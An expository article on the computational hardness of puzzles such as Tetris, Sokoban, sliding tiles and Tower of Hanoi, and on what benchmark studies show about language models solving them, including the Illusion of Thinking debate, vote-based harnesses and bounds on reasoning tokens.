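Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within a factor of *p*^(1−ε) of the largest possible number of pieces placed or rows cleared, where *p* is the number of pieces in the list and ε is any fixed number above zero. If ε is ½ and the list has a million pieces, the factor is 1,000. A method with that guarantee would, roughly speaking, have to distinguish lists that a perfect player can finish from lists on which a perfect player loses within a thousand pieces. As ε shrinks, the factor approaches *p* itself. Placing one piece and then giving up is already within a factor of *p* of the longest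 possible game, so a fast method can guarantee little more than that.

The height of the stack is hard to approximate within a factor of 2 − ε. For example, no fast method can guarantee a stack at most 1.99 times as high as necessary unless P equals NP. If the reservoir stays shut, the O pieces pile up on top of it to about the reservoir's own height, so the stack is about twice as high as it would otherwise be. All these results concern the worst lists and boards, and a method could still do well on most others.

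### Narrow boards and few shapes

*Tetris is NP-hard even with O(1) rows or columns* (Asif, Coulombe and colleagues, 2020) proves that clearing the board and surviving the list both stay NP-complete on boards with only 8 columns and any number of rows, or only 4 rows and any number of columns. In the 8-column version, the buckets are stacked along a corridor two squares wide, through which the pieces fall. Extra columns can start out full, so the result covers the usual width of ten. But the boards are extremely tall. By the paper's formula, the six numbers in the example would need 593 rows.

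Asif and colleagues also show that boards with two columns are easy. Every occupied row has exactly one filled square, so the board can be described as a list of lefts and rights, and each new piece in effect changes only the top of that list. In 2020 it was still unknown whether boards with three to seven columns, or with two or three rows, are easy.

The 2004 construction uses five of the seven shapes. *Tetris with Few Piece Types* (Demaine, Hall and Li, 2024) proved that clearing the board is NP-hard with any two of them. It also proved that counting the different ways to clear the board is #P-hard for any two shapes, which makes it at least as hard as counting the different pizzas that would satisfy all the friends in the earlier example. The proofs depend on the Super Rotation System, the standard in modern Tetris. When a piece has no room to turn, the game tries up to four shifted positions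 before rejecting the rotation, which lets pieces turn corners inside narrow tunnels.

In *Tetris is Hard with Just One Piece Type* (March 2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues reduced the number of piece types needed for hardness to one. Under the same rotation system, clearing and survival are NP-hard when every piece in the list has the same shape, for any shape except O. The list then specifies only how many pieces arrive, so all the difficulty lies in the starting board. The result for I was surprising because the 2002 paper had suggested that a list of I pieces would be easy. That result requires a board filled nearly to the top. If the top three rows are empty and the board is at least seven rows high, a player who receives only I pieces can survive forever.

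The O piece was the last piece without a hardness result. *Tetris Survival is Hard with Only O Pieces* (Ishibashi, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, November 2026) gives one for survival. Its board has an empty column along the right edge, one cell wide, which no O can enter. No row ever clears, so the player has to fit as many two-by-two squares as possible into the remaining space. Corridors two cells high act as wires. The O pieces in a corridor can sit in either of two positions, one cell apart, which stand for "true" and "false".

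Tetris is more than a packing problem because each piece must reach its place from the top through squares that are still empty. Ishibashi and colleagues give a small board that has room for six O pieces, but no player can place all six because two of them block each other's path. They therefore had to find an order of play that works, which fills the far ends of the corridors first. The hardness of clearing a board with only O pieces remains open.

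### What the theorem leaves out of the real game

The theorem does not cover the empty start, the random pieces or the fixed 10-by-20 board of an ordinary game. The problem is technically easy on a board of fixed size, as explained earlier. Even the six-number example needs a board almost six times as tall as the real one.

Every hardness proof for ordinary Tetris pieces described above relies on an elaborate starting board. Demaine and colleagues called the game's complexity from an empty board a major open question. Asif and colleagues settled it only for a generalized game with pieces of up to 65 squares. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, a suitable list of pieces can produce essentially any board from an empty one, so the boards in the proofs can arise in play. This doesn't show that the game is hard from an empty board, because a player given those pieces could choose to build something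 else.

The effect of hidden pieces is better understood. Gehnen and Venier (2024), in *Tetris Is Not Competitive*, construct lists of pieces that defeat any player who sees only a fixed number of pieces ahead, although a player who knew the whole list could clear the board and carry on. The lists begin with S and Z pieces that force the player to fill the board almost to the top. The next piece can go in more than one place. A run of harmless pieces, longer than the player's preview, then repeatedly returns the board to the same position. The decisive pieces arrive after this run, chosen so that they don't fit with where the player put that earlier piece.

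Therefore, no strategy with a limited preview can guarantee any fixed fraction of what a player with full knowledge could achieve. This supports the intuition behind the offline theorem that knowing the future makes Tetris easier. But the construction uses an opponent who chooses pieces in response to the player, which a random generator does not do. Demaine and colleagues left open how hard it is to play well against random pieces.

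Many modern versions also restrict the randomness by dealing pieces in groups of seven that contain each shape once, a method known as a 7-bag. Brunner and colleagues proved that clearing a given board is still NP-hard when the list of pieces must be one that a 7-bag could produce. But Gehnen and Venier cite a strategy that never loses under this rule on a standard board if the player can see three pieces ahead and put one aside for later.

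### Piece sequences that end every game

With fully random pieces, no strategy can keep a game going forever. *How to Lose at Tetris* (Burgiel, 1997) proves that strictly alternating S and Z pieces end any game on the standard board within 69,600 pieces, even if the player knows the sequence in advance.

Bristow's *Cheating at Tetris* summarizes the argument. S pieces stack neatly on S pieces and Z pieces on Z pieces, but the two don't fit together, so the player does best to keep them in separate lanes, each two squares wide. Ten columns make five lanes, so one shape gets three lanes and the other gets two. Both shapes arrive equally often, so the two lanes fill faster, and eventually the player has to put a piece into a lane of the wrong kind, which creates a hole. At most 240 pieces can pass before another hole appears. The player can repair at most 240 holes in the whole game, and the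 board can contain at most 50 others, so the game can last at most 290 × 240 = 69,600 pieces.

Gehnen and Venier found a much shorter sequence, which uses longer runs of S pieces followed by longer runs of Z pieces. They calculate that 435 pieces are enough to defeat any player on a standard board. If a generator picks each piece independently, such a sequence will eventually occur with probability 1, so every game almost surely ends. This hardly matters in practice, because the chance that the next 435 pieces form that exact sequence is about 1 in 10³⁶⁸.

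### How long simple programs last

Programs that play ordinary Tetris can last a very long time. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) reviews more than two decades of them. When a piece appears, most of these programs score the board that would result from each place the piece could land, typically about 17, and choose the placement with the best score. They don't search through future pieces.

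One of the best-known scoring formulas comes from Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player and adjusted the weights by trial and error:

score = −4 × holes − wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

Wells are narrow open shafts, and deep ones count disproportionately. Transitions are changes between filled and empty squares along a row or column, and measure how ragged the stack is. The eroded-cells term rewards placements that clear rows containing squares from the piece just placed. The formula cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game.

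| How the program got its weights | Year | Average rows cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with two features | 1996 | 30 (board 16 rows high) |
| Learned, with 21 features | 1996 | 2,800 (board 19 rows high) |
| Dellacherie, by hand | 2003 | 660,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | 2006 | about 350,000 |
| Cross-entropy method, more features | 2009 | 35 million |
| Policy iteration | 2013 | 51 million |

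The cross-entropy method tries many random sets of weights, keeps the best-performing ones and draws new sets close to them. Policy iteration estimates the value of each placement by simulating play from it, then adjusts the program to prefer placements with higher estimates. At two and a half pieces per row, clearing 51 million rows takes about 128 million pieces.

These averages are only roughly comparable. Algorta and Şimşek warn that small rule changes cause very large differences in score, and that results vary greatly from game to game. Dellacherie's games ended when a new piece had no room in the middle of the top row, whereas some other researchers let play continue, so the table understates how good the formula is. Another program averaged 480 million rows, but it could also see the next piece.

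The programs succeed because ordinary play lets them recover from mistakes. A player can leave a hole, clear the rows above it and fill it later, but the boards in the hardness proof have no spare squares. Preferring low landings helps in the ordinary game but would fail on the six-number board. If the numbers arrive in the order 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and the player always chooses the lower bucket, the two buckets end up with 19 and 21.

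People also had to work out which features the formulas should use. When Algorta and Şimşek wrote their survey, no deep-learning program that started from the raw squares had cleared more than a couple of hundred rows. They add that a weighted sum is probably not the best approach when four-row clears earn extra points, because the player must then build a deep well and wait for an I piece.

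## Sliding tiles, Tower of Hanoi and river crossing: finding a solution, finding the shortest, writing out a long one

In Sokoban and offline Tetris, it is hard to tell whether a solution exists. In some other puzzles, a solution is easy to find, but the shortest one is hard to find. In others, the shortest solution follows a simple rule but takes a very large number of moves. Tests of language models often mix these difficulties, and researchers have argued about which of them makes the models fail.

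### Three sources of difficulty

The sliding-tile puzzle is a square tray of numbered tiles with one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. The 8-puzzle uses a 3-by-3 tray and the 15-puzzle a 4-by-4 tray.

Exactly half of all sliding-tile arrangements have a solution. Each move swaps the gap with one tile. If the gap ends up where it started, it has made an even number of moves, because every step left needs a step right and every step up needs a step down. An even number of swaps can never exchange just two tiles and leave the rest in place. A program can quickly test whether an arrangement is solvable. Finding a solution is also easy, because the player can place the tiles row by row. On an *n*-by-*n* tray, the number of moves grows roughly as *n*³.

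Finding the shortest solution is much harder. Daniel Ratner and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1986 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a board has a solution of at most *k* moves. The player can always reach the goal, but checking whether a shorter route exists may require an enormous search.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and must transfer the whole stack to another peg. Before the largest disk can move, all the others must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks need 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

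The player can find these moves by following a simple rule, without any search. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cycle. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The only difficulty is following the rule to the end without a mistake.

In Rush Hour, cars on a grid can drive only forwards and backwards, and the player must free one marked car. Gary Flake and Eric Baum proved in 2002 that deciding whether this is possible on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Hearn and Demaine gave a simpler proof using constraint logic, and showed that the same is true of sliding dominoes in a tray, even if the player only has to move one particular domino. It is easy to tell whether a sliding puzzle has a solution when the tiles are square.

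Match-three games and 2048, which also appear in *lmgame-Bench*, have hardness results too. In match-three games such as Candy Crush, the player swaps neighbouring items to line up three of a kind, which then disappear. Luciano Gualà, Stefano Leucci and Emanuele Natale proved in 2014 that several natural questions about these games are NP-hard when the board can be any size. In 2048, each move slides all the tiles in one direction, and equal tiles merge. Stefan Langerman and Yushi Uno published a hardness proof for 2048 and similar games in 2016.

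| Puzzle | Question | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square tiles | Is there a solution? | polynomial time | Hearn and Demaine |
| Sliding square tiles | Is there a solution of at most *k* moves? | NP-complete | Ratner and Warmuth |
| Sliding dominoes | Can a particular piece move? | PSPACE-complete | Hearn and Demaine |
| Rush Hour | Can the marked car get out? | PSPACE-complete | Flake and Baum |
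| Match-three games | Can the player reach a given score? | NP-hard | Gualà, Leucci and Natale |
| 2048 | Can the player make a tile of a given value? | NP-hard | Langerman and Uno |

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a widely discussed test of language models on puzzles of adjustable size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

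- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other in a line with one gap between them. Checkers move only forwards, by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The two colours must change places, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
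- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The researchers mainly compared models that write reasoning tokens with closely related models that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. The model had to give the whole solution at once, and an answer counted only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. The solution did not have to be the shortest.

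On small puzzles, the models without reasoning tokens did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although most were far below their token limit.

Adding a solution algorithm to the prompt hardly helped. This surprised Shojaee and colleagues, because following steps should be easier than discovering them. That comparison is fair for Tower of Hanoi, but the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries every move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the models still had to search.

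The number of moves required predicted difficulty poorly across puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi instances that needed about 100 moves, but consistently failed river crossings that needed about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and typically made its first error on the fourth move.

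The number of positions was no better a guide. River crossing with three pairs has at most 2⁷ = 128 positions, since each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, while Tower of Hanoi with five disks has 3⁵ = 243. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that what the models saw in training matters more than the puzzle's computational complexity, but they did not test this explanation.

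### Impossible crossings and output limits

Alex Lawsen replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river crossings had no solution. A boat for three can bring at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues had also used it for six or more and counted every answer as a failure. They removed these cases from a revised version of their paper. They maintain that their conclusion still holds because the models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable.

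Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves. Finding a solution in Blocks World is easy, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, as with sliding tiles. The models may therefore have attempted a harder problem than the one the researchers scored. In the revised version, the prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

The objection about output limits is weaker because most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the final list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, and the list for 13 disks would not fit. Lawsen suggests instead that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and one model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

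This cannot account for most of the failures, because the models made wrong moves early. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues respond that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so they reveal little about reasoning. The programs do suggest that the models knew the rule for Tower of Hanoi and had difficulty applying it hundreds of times in a row.

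### Shorter answers and solvable rivers

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, usually making legal moves but shuffling disks back and forth without finishing.

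The river-crossing results were very different once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, or with a four-person boat, even with 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

A boat that holds four makes the puzzle simple because couples never have to separate. Two couples cross, one couple brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 couples. A boat that holds three can carry only one complete couple, so some couples have to split up, and the player must work out which combinations are safe.

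With five pairs, the river-crossing puzzle has at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 positions, which a simple program can list almost instantly. With 100 pairs, the same formula gives 2²⁰¹, which has 61 digits. The smaller puzzle was harder for the model, so a vast number of positions does not make a puzzle difficult if a simple pattern solves it.

### Sudden collapse and small errors

More recent models have shown the same sudden drop in accuracy. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of problem, among them Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small instances but fell on larger ones, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

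Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to brittle shortcuts. This inference does not work for Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that follows the correct rule but gets 1% of its moves wrong would solve five disks 73% of the time and eight disks only 8%.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks were labelled in random order, so that a memorized solution would not help. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. However, a constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

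### A million moves without an error

If small random errors are the main problem, software should be able to correct them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to complete Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write reasoning tokens before it answers.

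The software called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The software passed that position to the next call, so no call had to deal with a long history.

The software queried the model for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every alternative. It also discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such replies often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens.

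The calculation behind the voting is simple. Suppose that each reply is correct with probability *p*, that all wrong replies agree with one another, and that the winner needs a lead of *k* votes. The correct move then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the whole puzzle is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. If one reply in a thousand is wrong, a system without voting has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. Requiring a lead of three votes for each move raises that chance to about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per move.

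The method requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Errors must also be largely independent, since repeated votes do not help if the model keeps making the same mistake. In the run, two wrong votes on the same move were more common than they would be if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious replies reduced these shared errors.

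The prompt contained the strategy, so the model did not have to find a solution. The harness also divided the task into single moves and kept track of the position. The experiment therefore shows that the length of a solution need not be an obstacle when each step is easy and software can break up the work. It provides little evidence about puzzles in which the player has to search.

This approach can fail on a much shorter puzzle, even with a known strategy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the best strategy for both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call. With o4-mini, the error rate on Tower of Hanoi was at most 8% at every step for up to 12 disks, so voting could correct the mistakes. In Checker Jumping, the model made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the time at a few, where more votes only confirm the wrong move. GPT-5.2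 had the same problem with 15 checkers of each colour. That puzzle takes 255 moves, as many as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

Different models had trouble at different steps, so the steps themselves were probably not hard. Pushkin and Abbé reduced the problem by asking for eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and by combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour, up from 11 with single-move calls.

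### The 8-puzzle

Solutions to the 8-puzzle are short, so writing them out is much less work. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, half of the 9! ways to arrange eight tiles and a gap, and none is more than 31 moves from the goal. An ordinary computer can list them all in seconds. But *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) found that models failed most of the time, even though any solution counted.

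They tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random puzzles, ten from each of five difficulty levels. The models could not run code. One prompt gave only the rules, another added worked examples, and a third demonstrated a simple search that measures how far each tile is from its place. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% with the search examples and 22% with the ordinary worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the rules alone. Llama solved none with any prompt.

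Many answers contained an impossible move, usually because the model had lost track of the board. Others returned to an earlier position or stopped before reaching the goal. All the models did badly on the puzzles that needed the most moves, but success did not fall steadily as the minimum number of moves increased.

The researchers then allowed up to three more attempts from the last valid position. When they also described the previous error and gave the length of the shortest solution, GPT-5-Thinking reached 68%. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini improved to 18% when they continued from the last valid position without feedback.

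In the final experiment, each model received a list of legal moves and chose one per call. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, while GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they do not have to work out which moves are legal.

However, each prompt in the test contained the current board and the previous move, but no record of earlier boards or of any plan the model had made. A run ended as soon as a position repeated, which was hard to avoid without that record. The score of zero therefore reflects both poor planning and a lack of memory.

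### A 2026 retest on larger boards

Newer models do much better on a similar task. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used 4-by-4 trays, some with up to three blocked squares. They tested each model three times on each of 320 boards, whose shortest solutions were 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves long. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, and the model had to write its complete solution in one response, without tools or feedback.

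| Model | Boards solved | Shortest solution found | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The three strongest models made no illegal moves in their 960 answers each, so on this task they showed none of the state-tracking errors that were so common in 2025. They also solved every board in a further set whose shortest solutions took 50 or 60 moves, but their solutions averaged 71 to 99 moves more than the minimum, which made them more than twice as long as necessary. The weaker models' failures were mostly sequences of legal moves that did not reach the goal.

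These models reliably find a solution but usually miss the shortest one, which fits the theoretical distinction between the two tasks. The NP-hardness theorem does not explain the result, though, because it concerns trays that grow without limit. Cheng and Ling also selected boards on which every move of a shortest solution brings a tile one square closer to its place, which let them prove the length of that solution by adding up the distances. The retest therefore leaves out most ordinary boards, where the player sometimes has to move a tile away from its place to let another one past.

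## Why a hard problem can have easy levels

The theorem about shortest sliding-tile solutions covers trays of unlimited size, but Cheng and Ling tested models on a few hundred boards. Every test built on one of these puzzles has the same mismatch, because a hardness theorem applies to an infinite family of levels and doesn't set a minimum difficulty for any one of them.

### One level has no complexity class

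Any single Sokoban level, however large, either has a solution or doesn't, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer immediately. It may be unknown which program is right, but a problem counts as easy if a fast program for it exists. The same is true of any finite list of levels, because a program can contain a table of the answers. "NP-complete" and "PSPACE-complete" therefore describe the general problem, not a particular level or benchmark.

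The theorems imply that, unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time program gets infinitely many levels wrong. If a program failed on only finitely many, a programmer could fix it by adding a table of the correct answers. But the failures could be extremely rare, or occur only in enormous levels. The general problem also includes infinitely many easy levels. A corridor with a box near one end and a target at the other is trivial at any length, and a level that starts with a box in a corner away from any target is clearly unsolvable.

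The pizza puzzle (3-SAT) shows how rare hard cases can be. Suppose the friends choose their three wishes at random. Some pizza almost always satisfies everyone if there are far fewer than about 4.27 friends per topping, and almost never does if there are far more. In both situations, a program that only counts the friends and toppings is nearly always right. The difficult random cases are close to 4.27 friends per topping.

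### A fixed number of boxes

Sokoban becomes easy, meaning solvable in polynomial time, if the number of boxes stays fixed while the board grows. Suppose a level has *n* floor squares and *k* boxes. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to place the boxes, and the player can stand on any of the remaining *n* − *k* squares. Since C(*n*, *k*) is at most *n*ᵏ and *n* − *k* is at most *n*, the level has at most *n*ᵏ⁺¹ positions. This bound is *n*² for one box and *n*⁴ for three.

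A program can list them all. It begins with the starting position, tries the four possible moves, and adds any new positions to the list. It then does the same for each position on the list in turn, until every box is on a target or no new positions appear. It tries at most four moves per position and checks at most two squares for each move. The total work is polynomial for any fixed *k*, and the first solution the program finds is a shortest one.

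With 50 squares and three boxes, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 ways to place the boxes and 47 squares left for the player, which makes 921,200 positions. The program tries fewer than 3.7 million moves, which takes a laptop a few seconds at most.

| Boxes on 50 squares | Ways to place the boxes | Positions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,450 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 58,800 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 921,200 |
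| 4 | 230,300 | 10,593,800 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 95,344,200 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | about 411 billion |
| 25 | about 126 trillion | about 3.2 quadrillion |
| 49 | 50 | 50 |

The count falls again once the boxes fill more than half the board, because they leave so little room.

Practical solvers examine far fewer positions. The solver in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* records the region the player can reach without pushing a box, instead of the player's exact square. In an open room with three boxes, this reduces the number of positions from 921,200 towards 19,600. The solver also works backwards from the targets to find the squares from which a box can never reach a target, and it never pushes a box onto them.

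*Carrying is Hard* (2026) uses the same kind of count for Hanano, a puzzle with movable blocks. It adds that a small number of positions makes a game easy only if the rules are also quick to apply, as they are in Sokoban, since someone could invent a game with few positions whose rules no computer can apply.

The exponent in this bound still grows with each box. A problem is in the class XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed value of some quantity, even if the exponent depends on that value, as *Parameterized Complexity of Scheduling Problems in Robotic Process Automation* (2026) explains. Sokoban is in XP when that quantity is the number of boxes. Offline Tetris is not in XP when the quantity is the width of the board, unless P equals NP, because Asif and colleagues proved it NP-complete with only eight columns. Tetris does become easy when the number of pieces in the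 list is fixed, because there are then only polynomially many possible games.

The Sokoban hardness proofs avoid the bound by using more boxes as the levels grow. Culberson's computer needs boxes for every cell of its tape, and Potma's levels with exponentially long solutions need a box for every room. Many tests of language models use only a few boxes. *PACE* (2026), a paper on when a model should stop and plan again, sets the difficulty of its Sokoban levels by the number of boxes, because more boxes bring larger state spaces and, on average, longer shortest solutions. This measure is reasonable for small numbers of boxes, but a simple program can solve levels with so few boxes in polynomial time.

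Language models have failed even on easy levels. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested them on 55 generated levels, described in a formal planning language, with grids from 4 by 4 to 10 by 10 and one to four boxes. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 12.7% of them, and the smaller o1-mini solved 10.9%. Llama 3.1 405B, which does not produce reasoning tokens, solved none. Newer models have since surpassed all three. Sokoban's PSPACE-completeness cannot explain these failures, because even a level with 100 floor squares and four boxes has at most about 376 million positions, which an ordinary computer can list.

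### The limit on a model with a token budget

The theorems do limit language models in one respect. Current language models are transformers, neural networks that perform the same set of calculations for each token they write, using the text so far as input. The work per token grows only polynomially with the length of that text. If the number of tokens is also polynomial in the size of the level, the model's whole computation takes polynomial time.

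William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that idealized transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. The "chain of thought" is the tokens written before the answer, which newer papers on this topic call reasoning tokens.

Suppose a model could correctly determine whether any Sokoban level has a solution, using at most *n*¹⁰ tokens. Sokoban would then be in P, and so would every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP, because they all reduce to Sokoban. So unless P equals NP, any model limited to *n*¹⁰ tokens must fail on infinitely many levels. The same argument works for offline Tetris.

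The same conclusion holds for a larger network, a better prompt, an agent that plays for a polynomial number of turns, or a harness that asks the model the same question many times and counts votes, because each is still a polynomial-time computation. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the argument also assumes that random choices don't make NP-complete problems easy, which theorists widely believe. The argument needs no unproved assumption when the task is to write out full Sokoban solutions, because even the shortest solutions to some levels are too long for any polynomial budget.

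This is the strongest argument that the proofs are relevant to language models, but it cannot be used to predict failure at any particular size. An exponential method that takes 2^(*n*/1000) steps needs barely more than one step at *n* = 200, while a polynomial method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps needs about 10¹⁷⁰ at *n* = 50. The theorems are therefore compatible both with a model that solves every level anyone will ever draw and with one that fails on a 4-by-4 grid.

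Real models also have a fixed limit on how much text they can handle, so they fail on levels that are too large. This limit is unrelated to NP or PSPACE, since it prevents even copying out a text that is too long. The hardness argument applies to every polynomial-time program, including a classical planner with a polynomial time limit, so it cannot explain why a model fails on a level that a planner solves.

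Merrill and Sabharwal also show that for every problem in P, including Sokoban with three boxes, some transformer can solve it if it writes enough tokens. But training may not produce that transformer, and the number of tokens needed can be very large. At ten tokens per position, writing out 921,200 positions would take more than nine million tokens, whereas Monti and colleagues allowed 32,768. A level that a laptop searches in seconds can therefore be far too large for a model to search exhaustively in writing. The model has to recognize which few pushes are worth considering, and the game's complexity class doesn't indicate how hard that is on a given level.

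### What the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis changed

If P differs from NP, NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time methods, but we can't infer from this how long the best method takes. For that, theorists relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. An internal Claude model had independently found a refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core method on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The method also counts all the solutions. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that a simpler refutation had appeared by late November.

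The completeness proofs for Sokoban and offline Tetris still hold because they only translate one problem into another, which works however long 3-SAT takes to solve. The new method also doesn't speed up every NP-complete problem. Computational Complexity points out that it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a list of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Tetris has a similar difficulty, since a formula describing a whole game would naturally need variables for each square of the board after each piece, far more than the number of decisions the player makes. Standard solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new method will never beat this technique,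 even on 3-SAT.

Many more precise lower bounds have lost their support, and some are now known to be false. If the hypothesis had been true, every method for fitting *n* exams into three time slots would have needed at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. But a 3-SAT formula can express the timetable with only three variables per exam, so the new method beats any such bound once *n* is large enough. Other bounds may still be correct, but their proofs rest on a false assumption. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which concerns the shortest network connecting a set of points, notes that many questions about whether known methods are optimal are open again.

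Most of these bounds can survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the satisfiability hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It implies that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps, or in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any other fixed *c* below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent eventually exceeds every such power of *n*. Under the satisfiability hypothesis, the exam timetable cannot be solved in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps either.

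Brunner and colleagues also give a general recipe for such bounds. If a reduction turns a formula of size *s* into a problem of size about *s*ᵇ, the exponent in that problem's bound is about the input size to the power 1/*b*. Proofs about games on flat boards often have to let wires cross, which can increase the problem's size to about *s*². The bound is then roughly 2^√*L* for a board with *L* squares, much less than the *L* × 2ᴸ positions that a full search of a Sokoban level might have to list. Calling a game "exponentially hard" leaves out the size of the exponent, which depends on the reduction and is what a test designer would most need to know.

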